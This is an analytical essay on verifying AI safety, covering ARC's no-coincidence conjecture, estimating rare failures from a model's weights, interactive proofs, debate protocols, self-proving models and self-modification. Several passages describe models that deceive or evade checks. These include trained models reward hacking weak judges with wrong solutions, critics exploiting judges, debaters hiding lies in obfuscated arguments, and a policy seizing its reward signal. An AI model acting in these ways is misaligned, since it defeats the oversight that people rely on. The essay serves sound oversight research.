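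Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Reversible means that every gate can be undone, so that no two inputs give the same output. The surprising property is

**P(C): no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.**

To see why P is surprising, suppose that C shuffles the possible strings at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

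**(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).**

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. On average, 1,024 of them should produce outputs that end in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and in this case the reason is obvious. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that a short string can convey it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

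1. For every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

With the right advice, V accepts every circuit that has property P, but it may also accept some that lack it. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the probability that P holds is about 1/e, or 37%. The structure of such a circuit doesn't show whether P holds, so V presumably has to accept all circuits of this kind. V would therefore be unsound as a safety check, and its acceptance would mean only that P is plausible given the circuit's structure.

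The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker than a famous statement that most complexity theorists believe to be false. Suppose V were never allowed to accept a circuit that lacks P, which is the natural meaning of replacing 99% with 100%. The advice would then be a certificate, and deciding P would be in NP. But deciding P is also coNP-hard, by a reduction from satisfiability:

1. Take any formula F with n variables, and divide the 3n bits of a new circuit C′ into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each.
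2. Let C′ leave everything unchanged if F(x) is true, and flip every bit of z if F(x) is false. Running C′ twice restores the input, so it is reversible.
3. Consider an input in which z is all zeros. The output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) is true.

An input that violates P therefore exists exactly when F is satisfiable, so P(C′) holds if and only if F is unsatisfiable. (The post has "satisfiable" here by mistake.) The advice for C′ would be short evidence that F has no satisfying assignment. Every coNP problem would then have short evidence for its "yes" answers, which means NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short certificate that V can check.

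ARC arrived at this version after rejecting two simpler ones. In the first, the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1. But many kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, and V could have tested the property by trying a few inputs. In the second, the property was that a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. Sampling is not enough to test this, but ordinary random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits are thought to behave much more like random shuffles.

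The conjecture remains unproved, and ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. It also covers only the existence of the advice π, which someone would still have to find. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names finding explanations as the likely main technical risk of ARC's programme.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC has since concentrated on predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than sampling can, a task on which success can be measured. Rare failures are the main motivation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model may notice an inconsistency, such as an unlikely president. The tester could instead choose the president's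 name and other details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the newspapers would be convincing. If an algorithm could work out from the weights that the failure has a nonzero probability, nobody would need to know which newspapers were the convincing ones.

A single ReLU unit shows how a network's average output can be estimated without samples. Suppose the unit computes max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The sum 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ then has the same distribution, so the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

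In a deep network the calculation is no longer exact, because the outputs of the first layer do not follow a bell curve and are not independent. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes an approximate description of the units' joint distribution from layer to layer, in the form of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones describe how much units vary and how they vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the layer width n grows.

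They prove that this beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The best new algorithm needs about

**n/ε² operations instead of n²/ε²,**

which is n times fewer. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it requires ε to be at most about 1/n.

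The experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the best versions of the new algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the new algorithms are often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

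Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of a rare event, a unit's total exceeding 3, in networks of width 256. They limited the computation to about that of 5,695 sample runs. If the event never occurred in 5,695 tests, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, and it outperformed every other method they tried down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

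This is strong evidence that examining a network's weights can reveal things that a feasible number of tests cannot. However, the accuracy is an average over randomly drawn weights, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular network, especially one with a deliberately hidden flaw. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the messages people send to a chatbot.

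Wu and colleagues list several problems that remain open even for random networks, including very deep networks and narrow networks that require high precision. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. Contestants receive a network's random weights and must estimate its average output using a limited number of arithmetic operations.

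### What is missing for trained networks

On trained networks, methods that analyse the internals do not yet perform best. Hilton describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The methods estimated the probability of a rare event, in which the model's top choice for the next token was a particular word. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on internals split the final layer's activations from each run into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs, which turned n runs into n² artificial ones.

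It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias. Hilton classes importance sampling as a black-box method, although it uses gradients, which a customer without the weights could not compute. The result is therefore stronger evidence that access to the weights helps than that explanations of what they do help.

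The cumulant method works on random networks because the distribution of their activations stays close to a bell curve. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests giving the algorithm advice about which ones matter and updating that advice at every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. Nobody has a working version of the update. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC does not think this works as stated.

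Ordinary training does not penalize a disaster that never appears in the samples. If developers could estimate the disaster's probability well enough from the model's weights, they could train the model to reduce it. Wu and colleagues tried training with estimates from the weights, teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

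In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned that year to lead it, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like the one that trains a network could also explain that network. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. ARC cannot yet explain even AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, to its own standard.

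### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that some of what a model does has no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training data, and an explanation has to take this as given. But an algorithm might also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, which could let a deceptive model go undetected. Matolcsi also doubted that anyone knows how to divide a limited explanation among the many things a model does so that it covers deception and leaves out what is irrelevant.

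In a 2026 reply, ARC accepts part of the first objection and changes its plan. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as two chess programs playing each other, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from the outside world. Among those facts, the algorithm should favor simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. For the second problem, ARC hopes to learn a single explanation, roughly the size of the model, during training and to use more computation on questions that need finer detail.

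This criterion is clearer, but it also makes the task larger, as the reply acknowledges. ARC concedes in another response that any realistic use of the method must deal with facts about the outside world, since models with potential alignment problems learn from real data. The part of the plan that handles such data has received less attention than the rest, and its success depends on explaining computational systems first.

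A complete explanation would not supply a specification either. Christiano expects that an estimator would never output that a model is trying to take over, because its calculations contain no concept of trying. Developers would have to ask for the probability of something observable, such as investigators finding something badly wrong when they look into an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, unless the model can also deceive the investigators. To cover that case, developers would have to ask about the causes of what the investigators see, and Christiano says that formulating this question still requires philosophical work.

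## Can someone else supply evidence of safety that is cheap to check?

A verifier that cannot find a proof of safety may still be able to check one. The developer, or the AI system itself, could search for a proof and hand it over as a certificate. One example is the proof for the small ReLU network whose output never exceeds 2.5. Branch and bound proved that network safe by splitting the problem into three cases, and the list of cases is a certificate. Anyone can check it by solving a linear program for each case, without working out which units to split on.

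### Why some safe systems may have no short proof

A counterexample is short evidence against an unsafe network, but a safe network may have no short evidence in its favour.

Suppose every safe ReLU network had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. Verifying ReLU networks would then be in NP. Since this problem is also coNP-complete, that would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. If they are right, then whatever format people choose for proofs, some safe networks have no proof short enough to read. More computing power for the developer would not help, because the obstacle is the length of the proof and not the search for it. In branch and bound, for example, the list of cases can grow exponentially. (The no-coincidence conjecture avoids this obstacle only because its verifier may accept some circuits that lack the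 property.)

This limit depends on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and it concerns the worst case. A developer needs a proof for only one network and may be able to write the proof while building the system, whereas verification after the fact has to work with the system already built.

### Proof by conversation

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a verifier that runs in polynomial time and chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small probability.

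For example, no assignment satisfies the formula (a or b) and (not a) and (not b), so a program that deletes a file whenever the formula is true is safe. To check this interactively, the verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "and" becomes multiplication, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab:

**g(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b).**

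The prover claims that g adds up to 0 over all four assignments. The two then proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of b, leaving a open, and sends the result, s(a) = a − a². The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) equals s(5), which is −20.
3. The prover sends t(b) = g(5, b) = −20 + 36b − 16b². The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = −20.
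4. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 3, and works out g(5, 3) from the formula. The result is −56, which matches t(3).

If we remove "and (not b)", setting a to false and b to true satisfies the formula. The correct s(a) becomes 1 − a², and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A dishonest prover who still claims a total of 0 has to send a different expression, such as a − a², which agrees with the correct one only at a = 1. At a = 5, the prover then has to defend another false claim, that the sum is −20 when it is −24. The final step will expose this unless the verifier picks a number at which the prover's next expression agrees with the correct one.

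This is the sumcheck protocol, which *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises in a proof assistant. The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a large prime. With 100 variables, 300 clauses and a prime near 10¹⁸, the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability below 10⁻¹³. The exchange takes 100 rounds, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. The converse also holds, a result written IP = PSPACE. Since PSPACE contains coNP, a verifier can in principle become almost certain that a network is safe even if no short proof exists. *iSMC* (2026) puts the idea to practical use in a model checker (a tool for verifying finite-state systems) that certifies its results through an interactive proof.

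The prover still has to add up about 10³⁰ terms to send the first expression for 100 variables, unless the formula has some structure that allows a shortcut. The last step also requires the verifier to evaluate the formula at a = 5 and b = 3, values that are neither true nor false. This is easy for a formula, but a person who can judge whether a particular answer is acceptable cannot extend that judgement to inputs that do not exist. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false in general when the computation can consult a black box such as a human judge.

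### Debate between two AI systems

Adding a second prover with the opposite goal avoids the problem with human judgement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each debater answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

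Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are up to 16. The right answer is six, but Alice claims seven, with four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. After two more splits, Alice might end up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and this one number. For primes up to 10³⁰, the same debate takes about 100 rounds.

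Irving and colleagues generalise this by proving that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters leads to the right answer. The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move…, so that a quick check succeeds?" Alice makes the "there is" moves, Bob makes the "for every" moves, and the judge does the quick check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can decide by reading only a number of places in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

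A debate about whether a ReLU network is safe lasts one move. Alice claims the network is safe, and Bob has to name a counterexample. If Bob fails, the judge accepts Alice's claim, but this is justified only if Bob would have found any counterexample that exists. Optimal play therefore requires Bob to solve the same problem that makes verification hard.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this is true is an empirical question. In their small experiment, debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

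### Arguments that hide their flaws

Experiments with human debaters soon found lies that were hard to refute. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and the standard example again concerns primes. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, but Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into 100 intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so both know that one of Alice's claims is false. But finding the false claim means factoring x, and there is no publicly known way to do that quickly on an ordinary computer, so Bob has to guess and usually loses.

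The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixes this by requiring Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

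A constant number of human judgements can still be large. When judgements vary from person to person, Alice predicts how often people would agree with a step, and the protocol compares her prediction with a sample of judgements. With the published constants, even an argument that is fairly insensitive to individual judgements would need a sample of about 20 million. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so a practical version could need far fewer judgements.

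A more basic limit is that doubly-efficient debate works only if a proof of polynomial length exists. It lets the judge check a long proof with little computation, but if a safe network has no polynomial-length proof of safety, Alice has nothing to write out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to avoid both problems. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot exploit Bob's uncertainty.

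However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing slight doubt about every subclaim. An honest Alice is sure to win only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. If it needs every one of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim as a precaution.

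The theorem shows that for every strategy Alice uses, Bob has a good strategy that needs only moderately more computation, but it doesn't show that training will find that strategy. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, and the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

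*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these weaknesses. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she lists must then be wrong, so picking one at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. Over d rounds, Bob succeeds with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is 4 in this example. With 99 papers per claim and five rounds, the full argument contains 9.5 billion claims, but about 4⁵, or 1,024, debates are enough to expect one success. The guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

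Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgement is a black box. This limits how much debate can help with proving that a system is safe on all inputs. The obvious way to break up such a claim is to divide the inputs into regions and claim that each is safe. Every subclaim then has to be true, so ρ equals the number of regions and debate takes no less work than checking them all. A stable argument would have to break the claim up differently, and nobody knows when that is possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for precise claims of this kind and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

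Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough under the same condition, that the conclusion still holds when a small share ε of the human judgements is wrong. The verifier can then spot-check roughly 1/ε of the judgements. Other researchers had already shown that no such method works for every computation.

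### Experiments with debate

Experiments since 2025 have tested whether debate helps a weaker judge, with mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

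*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges who saw a critique with judges who saw only the first model's defence of its answer. On coding and logic problems, a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the score further.

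Debate seems to help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer, did not help. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the change was not statistically significant.

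These experiments used individual questions with known answers. They provide some evidence that criticism helps a weak judge, but none tested whether debaters can find a rare flaw in a large model.

### Proving one answer at a time

Another approach is to train a model to prove each of its answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call such models self-proving. After answering, the model takes part in an interactive proof with a human-written verifier for the task. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute greatest common divisors this way. A proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, for example, only needs to show that 53 divides both and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any common divisor must also divide the difference, so none can be larger than 53.

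The model can learn to prove its answers either by imitating successful proofs or by reinforcement learning, with the verifier's acceptance as the reward. It succeeds only on average, so it might prove its answers on 95% of inputs drawn from some source and fail on the rest. The verifier's soundness, however, means that it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability s, for every input and every model, including a deceptive one.

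This difference matters for safety because the proofs concern different statements:

| Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| φ(x, y) holds for this input x and this output y | One answer |
| φ(x, f(x)) holds for at least 99% of inputs from a given source | Average behaviour |
| φ(x, f(x)) holds for every x | The whole model |

A proof of the first statement provides no information about the model's next answer. But if a system releases only answers that come with a valid proof, the system rarely violates φ on any input, even though nobody has proved anything about the model inside it. Hasan suggests this for self-driving vehicles, where each decision would come with a proof that it respects rules such as a minimum stopping distance.

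The approach requires a condition φ that a program can check for a single output. Such a condition exists for greatest common divisors but not for honest advice. Checking φ can also be as hard as the original problem. If a user asks for a program that never deletes a file, the output is itself a program, and proving it correct means proving that it deletes no file on any input.

Interactive proofs can also support the second statement. In 2021, Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied how to check that a model from an untrusted source is nearly as accurate as the best in its class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general protocol in which the verifier supplies the labelled examples and the prover does the computationally demanding search for a good model. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman use two competing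 provers to choose the better of two models. The provers report the correct answers and the models' outputs on sampled inputs. If the reports conflict, the verifier needs to check only one disputed value, though this may take an expensive physical experiment, and from then on trusts the prover who was right about it. The most precise version can require exponential work from the provers, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. The verifier learns only which model has the lower average error, and that model may still fail on a rare input.

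*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, so no one has to write a verifier by hand for each task. But a trained verifier lacks the soundness proof that a hand-written one can have.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Debate and self-proving models are both based on a general belief that checking something takes less work than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes this as a principle to build on. People struggle to find bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily evaluate a possible bug that a model points out. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives further examples, such as solving sudoku puzzles, and building websites that take years to make but little time to try out.

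In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth argues that people expect checking to be easier because they are thinking about NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whether checking is easier affects how much work people can safely hand over to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano considers checking easy in general, and that anyone who shared this view would consider delegation fundamentally viable.

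Several replies to Wentworth's post object that the example compares different tasks. The person writing the program can choose an easy one, while the person checking has to deal with any program. If the writer also had to supply a proof that the program halts, checking would be easy. Similarly, in another example from the discussion, a number with exactly two prime factors is easy to produce by multiplying two primes but hard to recognise afterwards, unless the producer supplies the factors.

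One commenter adds that a buyer can send back anything unclear. A buyer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Someone defending the post answers that an adversary would look for cases that seem clear but are not. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The first commenter replies that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. That may be enough for ordinary work, where people can correct mistakes, but it is a weak standard when a single undetected failure could be catastrophic.

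Checking a reported flaw is usually easy, while checking that there are no flaws is a coNP problem or harder. Much of the disagreement disappears once these two tasks are separated. Another commenter makes this point about plans, noting that showing someone a plan does not make it easy to confirm that it contains no hidden message. Debate and AI critics replace the harder check with a search for flaws, but when the search finds nothing, the conclusion that there are no flaws is only as reliable as the searcher.

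Whether people can always recognise a flaw once someone points it out is an empirical question. A commenter defending the post argues that people would mostly fail to notice the cases they cannot understand, and that juries are notoriously unreliable even after hearing lawyers criticise each other's arguments. An opposing commenter answers that someone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by demonstrating an attack. That commenter also looked at entries from a contest for programs with deliberately hidden faults, and judged that laypeople could quickly recognise the faults once someone pointed them out.

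## How hard is it to specify a procedure that produces safe successors?

A developer who has checked one system usually wants to build a better one, which means finding a new design that is both safe and useful. In the worst case, finding a safe design is probably harder than checking one. The developer may also want to check a procedure that produces new systems, such as a training method or an AI that rewrites its own code. This is in the same complexity class as checking a single system, but it involves a much longer computation.

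### The tasks in symbols

Let safe(D, x) mean that system D's output on input x satisfies φ, and let capable(D) mean that D does its job well enough, for instance by reaching a certain score on a fixed set of tasks. Let G be a successor procedure, and let r be everything that can vary when G runs, such as random numbers and the data it receives. G(r) is the system that G produces given r.

| Task | Statement to establish | Class |
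|---|---|---|
| Check a design D | For every x, safe(D, x) | coNP |
| Find a design | There is a D such that capable(D) and, for every x, safe(D, x) | Σ2P |
| Check a procedure G | For every r and every x, capable(G(r)) and safe(G(r), x) | coNP |
| Find a procedure | There is a G such that, for every r and every x, capable(G(r)) and safe(G(r), x) | Σ2P |

These classes assume that designs and inputs have reasonable length and that D, G and the capability test run quickly. Checking a procedure involves two "for every" phrases, but this doesn't change the class, because r and x together act as one longer input and a single pair (r, x) is enough to refute the claim.

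If each successor builds the next one, the number of generations matters in the same way as the number of steps for a repeated ReLU network. The problem stays in coNP if the number is fixed and modest, but it is undecidable if there is no limit, because generation n could run a program T for n steps, delete a file if T has stopped, and otherwise write generation n + 1.

### Safe and useful at once

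Suppose the only design choice for a delivery robot is its top speed D, a whole number from 0 to 15 kilometres per hour. Each input x is a street in some condition, s(x) is the highest safe speed there, and safe(D, x) means that D is at most s(x). A robot with a top speed of 0 is safe on every street, so the design problem is difficult only because the robot also has to deliver parcels on time, which requires a top speed of, say, at least 6.

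The developer can alternate between proposing a design and looking for a counterexample, a loop that software engineers call counterexample-guided synthesis. For example, a top speed of 15 fails on a wet street with a limit of 9, so the developer tries 9, which fails on an icy slope with a limit of 7. If no street has a lower limit, 7 is both safe and useful. The loop is fast here because each counterexample rules out every top speed above that street's limit. In the worst case, a counterexample rules out only the design that failed, and the search may take up to 2ⁿ rounds for a design with n yes-or-no choices.

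If the icy slope had a limit of 4, every capable robot would be unsafe on that one street, which would be enough to prove that no capable robot is safe. Usually, different designs fail on different inputs, so proving that no capable design is safe means showing that for every capable D there is an x on which D is unsafe. Statements of this form make up the class Π2P, whose problems are the complements of those in Σ2P.

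In general, the design problem is as hard as any problem in Σ2P. Given any formula F(y, z), we can build a controller with switch settings y that crashes on input z if F(y, z) is false. A safe setting exists exactly when some y makes F true for every z, and deciding whether there is such a y is the standard Σ2P-complete problem. If we add a switch that turns the controller off, a safe setting always exists and the problem becomes trivial, so the hardness comes from requiring the controller to be both safe and capable.

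### Design with a perfect optimiser

Paul Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) describes a hypothetical box called Opt. Given a program U that scores strings of n bits, Opt returns the string with the highest score, using only n times the compute needed to score one string. For 100 bits, that is equivalent to 100 evaluations, instead of the roughly 10³⁰ needed to try every string.

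Two uses of Opt are enough to build a powerful but unsafe AI. The first finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a reward signal. The second finds a policy that earns a high reward according to that program. Such a policy may seize control of the reward signal. Christiano's challenge is to use Opt to build an AI that is equally capable but stays responsive to people's instructions, using at most a constant factor more computation.

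Opt can search for an input on which a given policy behaves badly. As one commenter on the post points out, a developer can therefore build a system that runs the policy only if Opt finds no such input, and at worst does nothing. But the developer can't use Opt to search directly for a policy with no bad inputs, because scoring each policy would require Opt, and the toy model doesn't allow Opt inside U. If Opt were an ordinary program, the developer could nest one search inside the other with only another factor of n. Such nesting is also why P = NP would make every problem in Σ2P tractable.

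Another commenter, Ofer, objects that the search for bad inputs requires a program that recognises bad behaviour, and doubts that anyone could write one, especially for a deceptive model. Christiano hopes to obtain most of that program from Opt too. The specification problem recurs here, because even a perfect optimiser requires φ in a form it can evaluate.

### The comparison with ciphers

In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai, a programmer known for work on cryptography, assigned the tasks involved in alignment to complexity classes. Dai then compared them with the way cryptographers deal with ciphers:

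| Task for AI | Class | Similar task for ciphers | How cryptographers handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a design | NP | Break a cipher | Individual researchers do it |
| Establish that a design has no flaw | coNP | Establish that a cipher is secure | Many people try to break it and fail |
| Design an aligned AI | Σ2P | Design a fast, secure cipher | The whole field takes part in government-sponsored contests |
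| Show that aligned AI is impossible | Π2P | Show that no cipher above a certain speed is secure | The problem stays unsolved |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Anyone can confirm that a cipher has been broken, but people trust a cipher largely because skilled people have failed to break it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show the limits of such evidence, since the affected algorithms were already protecting the internet when much more capable searchers examined them. Failure to design a fast, secure cipher is even weaker evidence that none exists.

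Christiano replied that problems in NP are not obviously easier to solve than problems in Σ2P. Both classes contain problems that nobody can solve, so success depends on extra structure in the particular problem. Dai accepted that this may be true of the computation needed, but said that people also have to be convinced that a solution works.

Christiano's reply is right as far as the computation goes. Dai infers the complexity classes from the form of the statements, and those classes describe the worst case. "There is a bridge that carries traffic and withstands every permitted load" has the same form as the alignment problem, yet engineers routinely design such bridges because they need only one design and can choose one they know how to analyse.

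Dai's point about convincing people matters more for safety. It also suggests the narrower task of finding a design together with a clear argument that it is aligned. Dai places this task in NP, because people can check a short argument instead of checking every x. Some safe designs may have no such argument, so the search can fail even when a safe design exists. Dai would consider this bad news, since nobody could then recognise the safe design.

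### Self-modification as an operator

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, studies systems that rewrite their own code. An operator Φ takes the code of any system and always returns the code of its successor. Applying Φ repeatedly gives a chain of systems. The theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every system D, whether D and Φ(D) have the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. It has three conditions:

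1. A program that runs forever without output counts as unsafe.
2. Φ depends only on behaviour, so two systems with the same outputs have successors with the same outputs.
3. Φ turns the silent program into another unsafe program, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under the second condition, keeping the same safety status is a behavioural property. The silent program has this property because it is unsafe before and after, while the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it. Rice's theorem therefore applies to the preservation of safety instead of safety itself.

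The theorem does not imply the two stronger conclusions that Gumbau Mezquita draws. One is that, even when a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be safe. The other is that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The paper's example contradicts the first conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it eventually answers every input. The operator Φ keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes the successor run forever on every other input. The successor is therefore never safe, and predicting this takes no computation. The theorem still holds for Φ, but only because comparing the successor with the current program requires knowing whether the current program is safe.

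The first conclusion is true of some other operators. Suppose the current system prints the text of a program T and stops, which is certainly safe. Its successor runs T in a sandbox and deletes a file if T stops. Deciding whether the successor is safe means solving the halting problem.

A simple chain of systems is a counterexample to the second conclusion. Suppose system n prints the first n primes and stops. Each generation behaves differently from the last, but we can prove that none of them ever deletes a file by reading the code they share.

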